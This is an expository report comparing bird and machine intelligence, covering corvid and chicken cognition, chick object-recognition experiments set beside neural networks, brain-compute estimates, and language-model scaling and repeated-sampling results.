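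This explanation requires ostriches to be less intelligent than crows, and there is little evidence that they are. A collection of 2,608 reports of new behaviour in birds included none about ostriches, although many people see them on farms and in animal parks. But Ströckens and colleagues knew of no experiments on how well ostriches reason.

They also compare corvids with monkeys. Each half of a corvid's brain has 200 to 300 million associative neurons by their rounded figures, while half of a rhesus macaque's prefrontal cortex has 68 million and half of a baboon's has 115 million. By the same comparison, an ostrich, with 124 million, would rank above a baboon, and a chicken would have two thirds as many as a macaque. This comparison favors birds because it counts nearly all of their associative tissue but only one of the monkeys' associative areas, the prefrontal cortex.

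### What chickens can do

Chickens can do more than their reputation suggests, even a few days after hatching. In *Arithmetic in Newborn Chicks* (2009), Rosa Rugani, Lucia Regolin, Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues raised chicks with five identical objects. Young chicks become attached to objects they grow up with and prefer to join the larger group of them.

The researchers hid three of the objects behind one screen and two behind another while a chick watched. The chick usually went to the screen that hid three, even when the researchers controlled for the total area or outline of the objects. In a harder version, they then moved some of the objects from one screen to the other. For example, if four objects start behind the left screen and one behind the right, and two then move from left to right, the right screen hides three and the left hides two. The chicks still tended to choose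 the screen that hid more, and they couldn't have done so just by following the first or last movement.

Vallortigara and colleagues (1998) tested whether chicks can keep track of objects they can't see. Five-day-old chicks watched a ball disappear behind one of two screens, then had to wait before searching for it. They could remember the right screen for about three minutes, or about one minute if a partition blocked their view of the screens while they waited.

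Adult hens also have some self-control. Abeyesinghe and colleagues (2005) let them choose between a small meal after a short wait and a larger one after a longer wait. When the larger meal was big enough, the hens tended to choose it, though the extra wait was only a few seconds.

Lori Marino's review *Thinking Chickens* (2017) collects many results like these and argues that chickens are in many ways as cognitively complex as other birds and mammals. The results do show that chickens have abilities beyond simple reflexes. But a list of successes doesn't show how chickens compare with other animals, because it leaves out how much training each animal needed and what else it could do with what it had learned. Ströckens and colleagues cite Marino's review but note that when researchers compare pigeons and corvids directly, the pigeons need much longer training to reach the same level and are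 far less able to apply what they have learned to a slightly different task.

Extra speed would shorten a pigeon's training, but the pigeon might still have to learn each new version of the task from the beginning.

### Caching, planning and tools

Western scrub jays, which belong to the crow family, hide food and come back for it later. Clayton and Dickinson (1998) let them hide worms and peanuts. The jays prefer worms, but worms rot sooner. After four hours the jays looked for the worms first, but after five days, jays that had learned that worms rot went to the peanuts instead. They seemed to remember what they had hidden, where, and how long ago.

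Raby and colleagues (2007) tested whether jays could also prepare for the next day. The jays spent some mornings in a room where they got breakfast and others in a room where they got none. When they unexpectedly got a chance to store food one evening, they put more of it in the room without breakfast.

Ravens can also choose a tool for later use. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) taught five ravens to use a stone to open a box of food, then took the box away. When offered a choice of objects later, the ravens usually picked the stone, even when they couldn't use it until the next day.

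This may need less foresight than it seems to. Lind (2018), in *What Can Associative Learning Do for Planning?*, simulated a learner that simply gives more value to things that have led to food. It also came to choose the tool, without imagining the future. The ravens had already received food for using the stone, so the experiment can't rule out this explanation.

New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs to pull insects out of holes. Kenward and colleagues (2005) raised some by hand and found that they began to use twigs as tools without seeing another bird do it, so part of the skill is inborn. Rooks don't normally use tools in the wild, but Bird and Emery (2009) found that captive rooks could choose suitable stones and sticks and even bend wire into a hook. This suggests that corvids have some general ability to solve problems as well as inborn habits for particular tasks.

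Experimenters have also given ravens a version for birds of the physical and social tests described in the last section, which were used to compare children with apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that by four months old, the ravens performed much like chimpanzees and orangutans, except on spatial tasks.

Crows and parrots don't match apes at everything. *Decision-making flexibility in New Caledonian crows, young children and adult humans* describes a test in which crows had to consider several things at once to choose the right tool. The crows struggled at first, as cockatoos had in an earlier study, but improved with more experience. Orangutans and three-year-old children did well. The birds may have struggled because they couldn't attend to all the relevant information at once.

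### The cylinder test

These experiments use different tasks, so their results are hard to combine into a ranking. The cylinder test is simple enough to give to many species.

An experimenter puts food in the middle of an opaque tube that is open at both ends. The animal learns to reach in through an end. Then the experimenter replaces the tube with a transparent one, so the animal can see the food through the wall. It must still reach in through an end, and it fails the trial if it touches the front of the tube first. Each animal gets ten trials.

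In *The Evolution of Self-Control* (2014), MacLean and colleagues gave this test and one other to 567 animals from 36 species. The species with the largest brains did best, and absolute brain size was a better predictor than brain size relative to body size. But only seven of the species were birds, and none was a crow, raven or jackdaw.

Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, repeated the cylinder test with 5 ravens, 10 New Caledonian crows and 10 jackdaws. The table puts their results beside some of MacLean's:

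| Animal | Trials passed | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100 percent | 368 cm³ |
| Raven | 100 percent | 14.5 cm³ |
| Orangutan | 99 percent | 377 cm³ |
| Jackdaw | 97 percent | 5.2 cm³ |
| Bonobo | 95 percent | 341 cm³ |
| Gorilla | 94 percent | 490 cm³ |
| New Caledonian crow | 92 percent | 7.3 cm³ |
| Rhesus macaque | 80 percent | 89 cm³ |
| Western scrub jay | 77 percent | 2.9 cm³ |

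Jackdaws scored slightly higher than gorillas, although their brains are about one ninety-fourth the size. Larger brains still went with better scores among the ten bird species, but this clearly didn't hold when birds were compared with mammals.

Kabadayi and colleagues suggested that the number of neurons might explain the result better than brain size. Olkowicz's counts appeared two months later, and a short commentary, *Bird brains*, cited them as support for this idea. But parrots are a problem for it. They have about as many pallial neurons as corvids with brains of the same size, but *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* found that four parrot species did much worse than the corvids. The parrots also improved a lot with practice.

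Great tits, by contrast, have brains only 3 percent the size of a raven's, yet they passed 80 percent of the self-control trials, according to *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*. Rhesus macaques got the same score, but few people would say a great tit is as intelligent as a macaque.

The test probably measures more than one thing. An animal may touch the tube because it can't resist reaching for the food, or because it has never encountered a transparent wall. Kabadayi and colleagues found that four of MacLean's seven bird species improved over the ten trials, which suggests that they were still learning what the tube was. All the corvids had encountered transparent surfaces before. Kabadayi, Jacobs and Osvath (2017), in *The Development of Motor Self-Regulation in Ravens*, found that young ravens had more trouble when they could see the food more clearly, and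 that they improved as they grew up.

Even a perfect score shows only that an animal can stop itself from making a useless movement. *The comparative science of “self-control”* argues that this isn't self-control in the usual sense, which involves giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. The test also can't distinguish between animals that score perfectly, so a raven's score of 100 percent doesn't show that it is a chimpanzee's equal.

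MacLean's second test had different results. The animal learns that food is under cup A, then watches the experimenter move it to cup B, and must choose B. A third cup never has food. *Self-control has a social role in primates* reanalysed the results and found that only monkeys and apes did better than chance. But each animal had just one trial, and only four of the seven bird species took part. New Caledonian crows did better on a similar test after they were trained to follow a human hand, so some animals may fail because they don't watch the experimenter.

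### Similar circuits from different beginnings

Birds and mammals last shared a common ancestor about 300 million years ago, and their brains look very different. A mammal's cortex has layers, while the cells in a bird's pallium sit mostly in clusters.

Bird and mammal brains are wired more similarly than this suggests. Stacho and colleagues (2020), in *A Cortex-Like Canonical Circuit in the Avian Forebrain*, traced nerve fibres in the brains of pigeons and barn owls. In the areas that handle the senses, they found fibres running in columns and others crossing them at right angles, much as in the mammalian cortex. *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* mapped the connections between regions of the pigeon's forebrain. As in mammals, these regions form closely connected groups, and a few hubs link the groups together.

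Three research groups studied chickens to find out how far these similarities come from a shared ancestor, and published their papers together in *Science* in 2025. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues compared embryos of chickens, mice and geckos, and found that the neurons for similar sensory circuits form at different times and places. This suggests that birds and mammals evolved the circuits separately. Zaremba and colleagues found that many inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, have stayed similar in birds and mammals, while the excitatory neurons, which activate others, have changed much more. Hecker and colleagues compared the stretches of DNA that help switch genes on in each cell type. They also found that the inhibitory neurons were very similar, and that the excitatory neurons of the chicken's mesopallium most resembled those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

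So a brain doesn't need a layered cortex to support complex thought, and evolution seems to have arrived at similar circuits more than once. But cortex-like wiring doesn't explain why crows are smarter than chickens, because pigeons have it too and nobody has shown that chickens lack it. If wiring does explain the difference, it must be through finer details that these studies didn't compare.

### Neuron counts and new ways to feed

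Comparing six species can't separate the effect of neuron count from the effects of their other differences. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* notes that Sol and colleagues (2022) used a much larger sample. They collected neuron counts for 111 bird species and compared them with more than 4,400 published reports of innovations, in which wild birds ate a new food or used a new feeding technique. For example, a gull might drop a rabbit onto rocks to kill it.

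Species with more neurons in the pallium innovated more often, even after allowing for body size and how closely the species were related. The number of neurons in the brainstem, which controls basic functions such as breathing, was a worse predictor. If anything, birds with more densely packed neurons innovated less, probably because small brains tend to be the densest.

People may report more innovations for birds they watch more closely. Sol and colleagues tried to correct for this by counting the papers published on each species, and they also allowed for whether it lives in towns. The result is still a correlation, and innovation is only one kind of intelligence. A crow that eats almost anything also has more chances to try a new food than a bird with a restricted diet.

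The study also found that birds tend to have more neurons in the pallium if they develop slowly after hatching. A chicken can walk and feed itself soon after hatching, while a young crow or parrot is helpless and depends on its parents for weeks. Slow developers also have longer to learn while an adult feeds and protects them, so it is hard to tell how much of their ability comes from the extra neurons and how much from the extra time.

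### A chicken with as many neurons as a crow

If every part of a chicken's forebrain were enlarged at the same neuron density, it would need to be 5.4 times as large for its pallium to have as many neurons as a carrion crow's. It would then have about 496 million associative neurons, more than a hooded crow and slightly fewer than a carrion crow. The lower part of the forebrain would have about 123 million neurons, also between the two crows. This part matters because it helps to choose between possible actions, and Ströckens and colleagues found that its neuron count rises closely with that of the associative areas.

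By these counts, the enlarged chicken would match a crow. If the number of neurons in each region matters most, we should expect it to learn new tasks faster than an ordinary chicken and apply what it learned more widely. The results from guppies and mice in the last section also give some reason to expect an improvement.

A chicken with extra neurons probably wouldn't behave like a crow. It would still have a chicken's instincts, with no inborn urge to hide food or pick up twigs. It would also hatch ready to look after itself and find its own grain from the first day, so it may have little reason to experiment. Its brain might also use the extra neurons poorly, because its connections didn't evolve for a larger brain. A fairer test would be to give the chicken a crow's long childhood as well and see whether it could solve the kinds of problems that captive rooks solve.

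Nobody has done this experiment, and the evidence from living birds is consistent with both size and design mattering. But it makes the chicken a weaker example of bad mental software. A chicken has 124 million neurons in its pallium, while a human has about 16 billion in the cortex, so much of the chicken's stupidity could come from having so few neurons.

Running a chicken faster wouldn't change that number, though copying it would raise the combined total. About 130 chickens together have as many pallial neurons as a human has in the cortex, and 10,000 chickens have 77 times as many. If only the total mattered, 130 linked chickens would be as capable as a person. A crow's extra neurons are in one brain that grew and learned as a whole, so its abilities are evidence for building a larger brain, but not for wiring several small ones together.

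## Newborn chicks and artificial neural networks on the same task

A chicken and a crow differ in their upbringing as well as their brains, so it is hard to say why one is cleverer. Comparing an animal with a computer is even harder. A network that recognises objects may have trained on millions of labelled photographs, whereas a young chicken learns without labels. If one does better on a test, the reason could be how it learns or the experience it learned from.

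*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) says that a fair comparison requires the animal and the machine to grow up in the same environment and take the same test. Researchers can't meet the first requirement with most animals because newborns need their parents. Chicks don't, so Justin and Samantha Wood's group at Indiana University can control every object the chicks see.

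### A week with one object

For *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations* (2013), Justin Wood hatched chicks in darkness and put each one alone in a chamber where two walls were screens. For a week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual one that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. As in Rugani's arithmetic experiments, the chick became attached to its object and tried to stay near it.

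In the second week, one screen showed the chick's own object and the other showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour. The chick passed a trial if it spent more time beside its own object. That object appeared from 12 ranges of viewpoints, 11 of them new, while the unfamiliar object always appeared from the range the chick had grown up with. On most trials, the unfamiliar object therefore looked more like the chick's earlier view, pixel by pixel, than its own object did.

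Computers ran hundreds of trials with each bird. Pak and colleagues report that 87 percent of the chicks recognised their object across the new views. (Their statistics cover 23 chicks, though a later paper from the group gives the number as 35.)

Chicks can develop invariant object recognition with very little experience. In *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, Wood and Wood (2015) found that three images of an object, taken 15 degrees apart, were enough. But the kind of experience matters. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks learned to recognise objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects.

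### Networks in a copy of the chamber

The group built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine to give networks the same visual surroundings as the chicks. A virtual chick moved around the chamber and turned its head while a camera recorded the view in front of it. The researchers trained networks on these images alone, without labels.

The artificial networks were of two main kinds. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image, so its design builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a shape can appear anywhere. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and has to learn how the patches relate.

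One training method uses time as a teacher. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, which we can call its description. Training makes the descriptions of images less than about 300 milliseconds apart more similar, and the descriptions of other images more different. For the image at time t, it reduces

−log [ (e^(s(t, t+1)/τ) + e^(s(t, t+2)/τ)) / Σ e^(s(t, k)/τ) ]

where s is the similarity between two descriptions, the sum covers all the other images in the batch, and τ is a constant set to 0.5. The object turns only slightly in 300 milliseconds, so the network gradually learns to give similar descriptions to different views of it.

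After training the network, the researchers froze it and added a readout, a single layer that uses the network's descriptions to decide which of the two objects an image shows. The readout did learn from labelled images. In the main test, it trained on images from 11 of the viewpoint ranges and had to classify images from the twelfth.

For *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) collected 80,000 images for each of the chicks' four rearing conditions. With this readout, their time-trained transformers did as well as the chicks or better. Convolutional networks outscored the transformers by 7.3 percent.

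Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, tried five ways of training a convolutional network on 10,000 images per condition. The networks scored between 68.5 and 82.6 percent, where guessing would give 50. The researchers also varied the number of layers:

| Convolutional network | Untrained | After training |
|---|---|---|
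| 4 layers | 52.5 percent | 77.2 percent |
| 10 layers | 60.1 percent | 88.9 percent |
| 34 layers | 76.1 percent | 80.3 percent |

(The network with 4 layers learned from time. The figures for the other two come from a method that uses artificially altered copies of each image.)

Extra layers helped a lot before training, but after training the network with 10 layers beat the one with 34. The smaller networks still gained more from training when the researchers used up to 80,000 images, so a shortage of data alone doesn't explain why the large ones gained less. In the 2023 study, transformers with 3, 6 and 9 layers did about equally well, and only the one with a single layer did clearly worse. So a network can be too small for this task, but beyond a fairly modest size, better training helped more than more size.

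Two learners can get the same score by making different mistakes, so Pandey and colleagues also compared which viewpoints were hard for the chicks and for the networks. Nearly all the time-trained networks matched the chicks' average pattern at least as closely as individual chicks did. This match is better evidence of similar learning than the scores alone, though the pattern has only 12 points.

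### What the scores measure

The readout trained on labelled images of both objects, which gave the networks help that the chicks never had. Nobody told a chick which object was which, and it had never seen the second object before the test. The networks did worse, but still well above chance, when the labelled images of both objects came from only one viewpoint range.

Another experiment in the 2024 study suggests that this help matters. The researchers trained the same kinds of network on video from cameras worn by adults in daily life, who had presumably never seen either object. These networks did about as well as those trained in the chamber, and several did better. So a network can score well without having learned anything about the chick's object before the readout is trained. Its descriptions only need to be generally useful, because the readout can learn the two objects from the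 labels.

Pandey and colleagues also ran a test without labels. They trained a decoder to redraw the familiar object from the network's description, then measured how badly it redrew each test image. The convolutional network and three of the four transformers made larger errors on the unfamiliar object, as they should if they recognised the familiar one. But with about 4,800 images, even a small difference is statistically significant. Assuming the errors follow a bell curve, we calculate from the reported result for the convolutional network that the familiar object would have the smaller error in about 57 percent of random pairs containing one image of each object, compared with 50 percent by chance.

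The answer to the 2023 study's question about data also depends on whether we count different images or total viewings. If a newborn chick's visual system learns from a new image every tenth of a second, and the chick sleeps half the time, it takes in about 3 million images in its first week. The networks had only 80,000 images, or about four hours' worth, but went through them 100 times. That makes 8 million viewings, more than twice as many as the chick had.

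### Machines that have to walk to the object

A chick passes the test by walking to the correct screen. Pak and colleagues gave their machines virtual bodies that could move and turn, and rewarded them during training for seeing new things. They raised 312 machines in the virtual chamber, 26 for each of three kinds of reward in each of the four rearing conditions.

When the other screen was blank, the chicks spent 88 percent of their time by their object and the machines spent 59 percent. Only 5 percent of the machines recognised the object across new views, compared with 87 percent of the chicks. Another 21 percent of the machines preferred the unfamiliar object.

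So networks match chicks when a readout supplies their answers, but fail badly when they have to act. Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. Babies younger than eight or nine months don't search for hidden objects, and Jean Piaget concluded that they don't know the objects still exist. Later researchers used easier reaching tasks, or measured where babies looked, and found signs of this knowledge much earlier. The babies Piaget studied may have known where the object was but been unable to organise a search for it.

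A machine can fail for similar reasons. A chick has a strong urge to stay with its object, but a machine trained to seek novelty has no particular reason to, even if it can tell the two objects apart. The machines that went to the unfamiliar object must have detected some difference between the objects. Pak and colleagues think the failure comes from the parts of the machine that handle memory and decisions, because similar visual networks succeed with a readout. But their machines had only two convolutional layers, while the smallest convolutional network in the 2024 study had four, so poor vision may be part of the cause.

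Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024), in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, gave their machines a better incentive, a reward that grew as the object filled more of the machine's view. Thirty-five chicks, and a set of machines in virtual chambers, were raised with one object that always appeared on the same background, then had to recognise it on new ones. The basic machines all learned to approach the object, but only the chicks could recognise it reliably when the background changed.

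A lack of motivation doesn't explain this failure as easily. The reward may still have contributed, since a machine received the same reward whether it looked for the object or the background. But the chicks' upbringing didn't separate the object from the background either, and the chicks still told them apart.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) suggests making such comparisons fairer by giving both sides the same limits, such as by showing people the blurry images that a network receives. For chicks and machines, that would mean matching bodies and incentives as well as surroundings.

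### Synapses and parameters

A cruder way to compare a brain with a network is to count their parts. The chicken's pallium has 124 million neurons. Researchers usually assume that each neuron in the human brain has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. If the same range applies to chickens, the pallium has between 124 billion and 1.24 trillion synapses.

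The networks that scored between 68.5 and 82.6 percent used a design called ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters. By this count, the chicken's pallium is 11,000 to 110,000 times larger. But GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which is within the chicken's range. GPT-3 could write an essay but couldn't find grain in a farmyard, so we can infer very little about what two systems can do from their having a similar number of parts.

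The comparison also treats a synapse as equivalent to a parameter, and there are several reasons why it isn't:

- A convolutional network uses each parameter many times. A filter with 9 parameters that covers every position in an image of 64 by 64 pixels makes 36,864 connections. A brain can't share a synapse between places, so it would need a separate one for each connection.
- Synapses are noisy, and each probably stores only a few bits. A parameter usually has 16 or 32 bits, though networks often work nearly as well with fewer.
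- The strength of a synapse can change for a fraction of a second or for years. In most networks, the parameters stay fixed after training.
- Brains also store information in which neurons connect at all, since synapses can appear and disappear. A network's designers usually fix its connections in advance.

A network can use the same parameter in many places, which makes a parameter more powerful than a synapse, but some of the other differences favour the synapse. Nobody knows how many synapses one parameter is equivalent to, and the number probably differs between a convolutional network and a language model.

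### Operations per second

Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, uses several methods to estimate how much arithmetic a computer would have to do to match a brain. One method multiplies the number of synapses in the brain by the spikes that reach each synapse per second and by the operations a computer needs to imitate the effect of each spike. Most neurons are quiet most of the time, so he assumes an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 1 to 100 operations per spike, this gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second for the human brain. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not to be enough to match what the brain can do, given the right software.

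The table applies this method to a chicken. The first row assumes 1,000 synapses per neuron in the pallium, one spike a second and one operation per spike. Each of the next four rows changes one assumption.

| Assumption changed | Synapses | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 124 billion | 124 billion |
| 10,000 synapses per neuron | 1.24 trillion | 1.24 trillion |
| 0.1 spikes a second | 124 billion | 12.4 billion |
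| 100 operations per spike | 124 billion | 12.4 trillion |
| Whole brain, 221 million neurons | 221 billion | 221 billion |
| Every high value together | 2.21 trillion | 221 trillion |

The whole-brain figure comes from Olkowicz and colleagues' count for the red junglefowl, the chicken's wild ancestor. Using it makes less difference than the other changes, and even that difference is probably overestimated, because many of the extra neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum with only a few incoming synapses each.

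The highest estimate is nearly 18,000 times the lowest. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a 2022 gaming graphics card, can do about 83 trillion operations a second, which is about 670 times the first estimate but less than half of the last. On most of these assumptions, a gaming computer already has enough hardware for a chicken's pallium, but nobody has written a program that makes it behave like a chicken. Either the high estimates are right or the missing part is the software, and we can't tell which from this method.

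### What evolution builds in

The networks start with random parameters, while a chick starts with a brain that evolution has shaped for hundreds of millions of years. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argues that animals learn much less of their behaviour than AI researchers tend to assume. Spiders can hunt without being taught, and a foal can walk within hours. On this view, training a network corresponds to both evolution and an animal's own learning, so comparing its training data with one animal's experience is unfair to the network.

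The genes can't contain a complete wiring diagram, though. Identifying one neuron out of 124 million takes 27 bits, so listing where each of 124 billion synapses connects would take about 3.3 trillion bits. A chicken's genome has about a billion letters, each of which holds two bits, so it has less than a thousandth of the space needed. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. He thinks it means evolution had to produce compact rules for wiring a brain, and that such rules may be useful in more situations than an exact plan would be.

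The limit also allows for a lot of learning. The Woods' group favours a theory that Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein call direct fit. According to this theory, a brain with a huge number of adjustable connections can learn what it needs from many varied views of the world, using general rules and no inborn knowledge of objects.

This theory may explain the chicks' sense of shape. Chicks raised with a single object can recognise things by shape rather than colour. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) trained transformers on 80,000 simulated views from such a chamber. The networks grouped new objects by colour before training and by shape afterwards. They failed to learn this when the researchers limited where the virtual chick could look or move, so the variety of views mattered more than the number of objects.

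However, the group's standard training for these transformers also altered the colours of most images at random, which directly teaches a network to pay less attention to colour. Pandey and colleagues found that a simulated retina could replace these artificial changes, but the retina is itself a product of evolution.

Other evidence suggests that chicks have some of their expectations before they hatch. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood, Ullman and colleagues raised eight chicks that never saw one object pass behind another. When their object moved behind one of two screens, all eight spent more time by that screen.

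The researchers then raised four chicks in a world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other. After thousands of these events, the chicks still waited by the screen where the object had disappeared. A learner that simply adapts to what it sees should have gone to the other screen. Four chicks is a very small sample, although each took many tests and all four behaved the same way. The chicks may also have been following a simpler rule, such as staying near where they last saw the object.

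Even an expectation present at hatching might be partly learned. Before an animal can see, waves of activity spread across its retina, moving smoothly, much as objects do. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, trained networks on up to 160,000 images of simulated waves whose settings were based on recordings from chicks. The early layers became sensitive to edges and the later ones to shapes, as in a newborn animal's visual system.

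This shows that learning before birth could produce such structure, but not that it does so in chicks. Evolution is still part of the explanation, because genes build the retina that makes the waves. The animal therefore inherits a very useful source of training before birth, even if no gene describes an edge. In the abstract of a talk, Samantha Wood takes a middle position, in which flexible, general networks develop their abilities by working with "structured, domain-optimized bodies".

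The results from the machines that had to walk also partly support Zador. These machines had identical designs and were trained in the same simple rooms, yet they ended up behaving very differently from each other, while nearly all the chicks learned the same thing. Even if general learning rules are enough, chicks must still inherit something that guides their learning in a useful direction, such as the urge to stay near the first object they see.

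### What such comparisons can establish

- When a network learns a task from a chick's simulated experience alone, that experience must contain enough information for the task. The result can refute a claim that nobody could learn it without inborn knowledge of objects.
- Matching scores don't show that a chick's brain learns in the same way. Matching mistakes make it more likely.
- A failure counts against one combination of network, body, training and reward. Another combination might succeed.
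- Researchers can change a network's size, training or reward one at a time and see which one matters. They can't yet do the same with most parts of a chick.
- Counts of synapses and operations can suggest when a computer is far too small to imitate a brain, though only within a factor of thousands. They can't show how intelligent either one is.

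## Language models: larger training, longer reasoning and more copies

A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and adds each token to the text before it predicts the next. Its owners can run it faster, start more copies of it, train a larger version, or let it write out more reasoning before it answers, none of which anyone can do to a chicken.

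### Faster chips

A model running on faster chips does the same arithmetic with the same parameters, so it gives the same answer, including any mistakes, in less time. The answer can still vary slightly because of rounding errors and the random numbers the model uses to choose its words. A model that writes 50 tokens a second needs 200 seconds for 10,000 tokens of reasoning. On chips 10,000 times faster, it would need 0.02 seconds.

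But in the same 200 seconds, the faster chips could run a larger model, or generate more attempts or a longer chain of reasoning, any of which can change the answer.

### Larger training

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their losses:

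L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the loss from the model being too small, and the term with D is the loss from training on too little text.

DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.993, including 0.052 from its limited size and 0.251 from its limited training data, so most of the avoidable loss came from training on too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues then used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.937, including 0.083 from size and 0.163 from data. Chinchilla also answered 67.5 percent of a large set of exam questions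 correctly, compared with 60 percent for Gopher.

By this formula, an infinitely large Gopher that read the same text would still have a loss of 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's. But *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula and got different constants, which give the infinite Gopher a slightly lower loss than Chinchilla. In both versions, increasing size can remove only the size term, and the returns diminish. With the original constants, halving the size term takes 7.7 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes 12 times as much text.

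The formula is now mostly of historical interest. Companies often train models on far more text than it recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run, and they add a lot of training afterwards. Loss also isn't the same as ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. That pace is close to the 15 points a year that Epoch reported for the period since April 2024 in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which was almost twice the earlier rate.

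Progress shows no sign yet of levelling off. But the companies changed size, data, training methods and reasoning time together, so we can't tell from the trend how much of the improvement came from hardware. The single overall score also doesn't show how models differ by subject. Astra has the highest score for mathematics, while Fable 5.1 is ahead on software engineering.

### Ten thousand attempts

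*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested what copies alone can do by giving models up to 10,000 separate attempts at each problem. The attempts differed only because the model chose its words partly at random. The paper measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right.

As with the chickens, how much copies help depends on whether a model's successes are spread over all the problems or concentrated on a few. The last column of the table shows the result the repeated-attempts formula would give if every problem were equally hard for the model.

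| Model and task | Solved in one attempt | Attempts | Solved at least once | If all problems were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, faults in real software | 15.9 percent | 250 | 56 percent | Nearly 100 percent |
| Pythia-160M, maths problems | 0.27 percent | 10,000 | 57 percent | Nearly 100 percent |
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02 percent | 10,000 | 7.1 percent | About 86 percent |
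| Eight Pythia models, programming contests | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

The copies helped a great deal, though much less than they would have if the successes had been spread evenly. With 250 attempts, DeepSeek's model even beat the best single-attempt system of the time, which solved 43 percent of the software faults. (The Pythia-160M result is less impressive than it looks. Only the final answer counted, and a small model with 10,000 attempts can guess many of those.)

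Brown and colleagues found that coverage c after k attempts often follows

c ≈ exp(a × k^b)

where a and b are negative numbers that depend on the model and the task. For the software faults, the results for 1 and 250 attempts give a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. The formula then predicts 27 percent for five attempts, and the true figure was 29.6. If the curve continued, 10,000 attempts would solve about 76 percent. The first 250 attempts add 40 points and the next 9,750 would add only 20.

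The Pythia models are the closest thing in these experiments to 10,000 separate chickens. None of them solved any of the contest problems, though the largest has 12 billion parameters. Gemma-2B, with about 2 billion, solved some. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia was trained on too little computer code. If so, neither more copies nor a larger model could make up for the missing training.

Given the same amount of computation, a model with 8 billion parameters making many attempts solved more problems at least once than a model with 70 billion making fewer attempts on three of four tasks. On the fourth, programming contests, the larger model was almost always the better choice. Five attempts by DeepSeek's model cost less than a third as much as one attempt by GPT-4o and solved slightly more of the software faults.

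### Choosing one of the answers

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct, so high coverage is useful only if something can identify the correct attempt. A program's tests or a proof checker can often do this, but ordinary maths problems have no such automatic check. Brown and colleagues tried choosing answers by majority vote and with a second model that scored each one. When they increased a Llama model's attempts at maths problems from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent, but accuracy with the best selection method rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

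Accuracy levels off as votes are added because extra votes don't change which answer the model is most likely to give. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20 percent of the time, one wrong answer 30 percent of the time, and many other wrong answers the rest of the time. With ten votes, either of the first two might win. With 10,000, the wrong answer almost certainly wins. If no wrong answer had more than 10 percent, the right one would win easily with the same 20 percent, so voting can work even when the model is usually wrong, as long as its errors are spread across many answers. After about 100 votes, the most likely answer is usually clear, and more votes rarely change the result.

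Brown and colleagues read 105 of the model's solutions that reached correct answers to easier problems. More than 90 percent used valid reasoning, even on those the model rarely solved, so a better verifier could identify more of the correct solutions by checking their reasoning.

Automatic tests aren't perfect verifiers either. In the programming contests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions known to be correct. For about 11 percent of the software faults, the tests sometimes gave different results on the same program.

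### Training a model to reason

Companies use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the text of successful attempts more likely and the text of failed attempts less likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this teaches a model to solve new problems or only helps it find solutions it could already produce.

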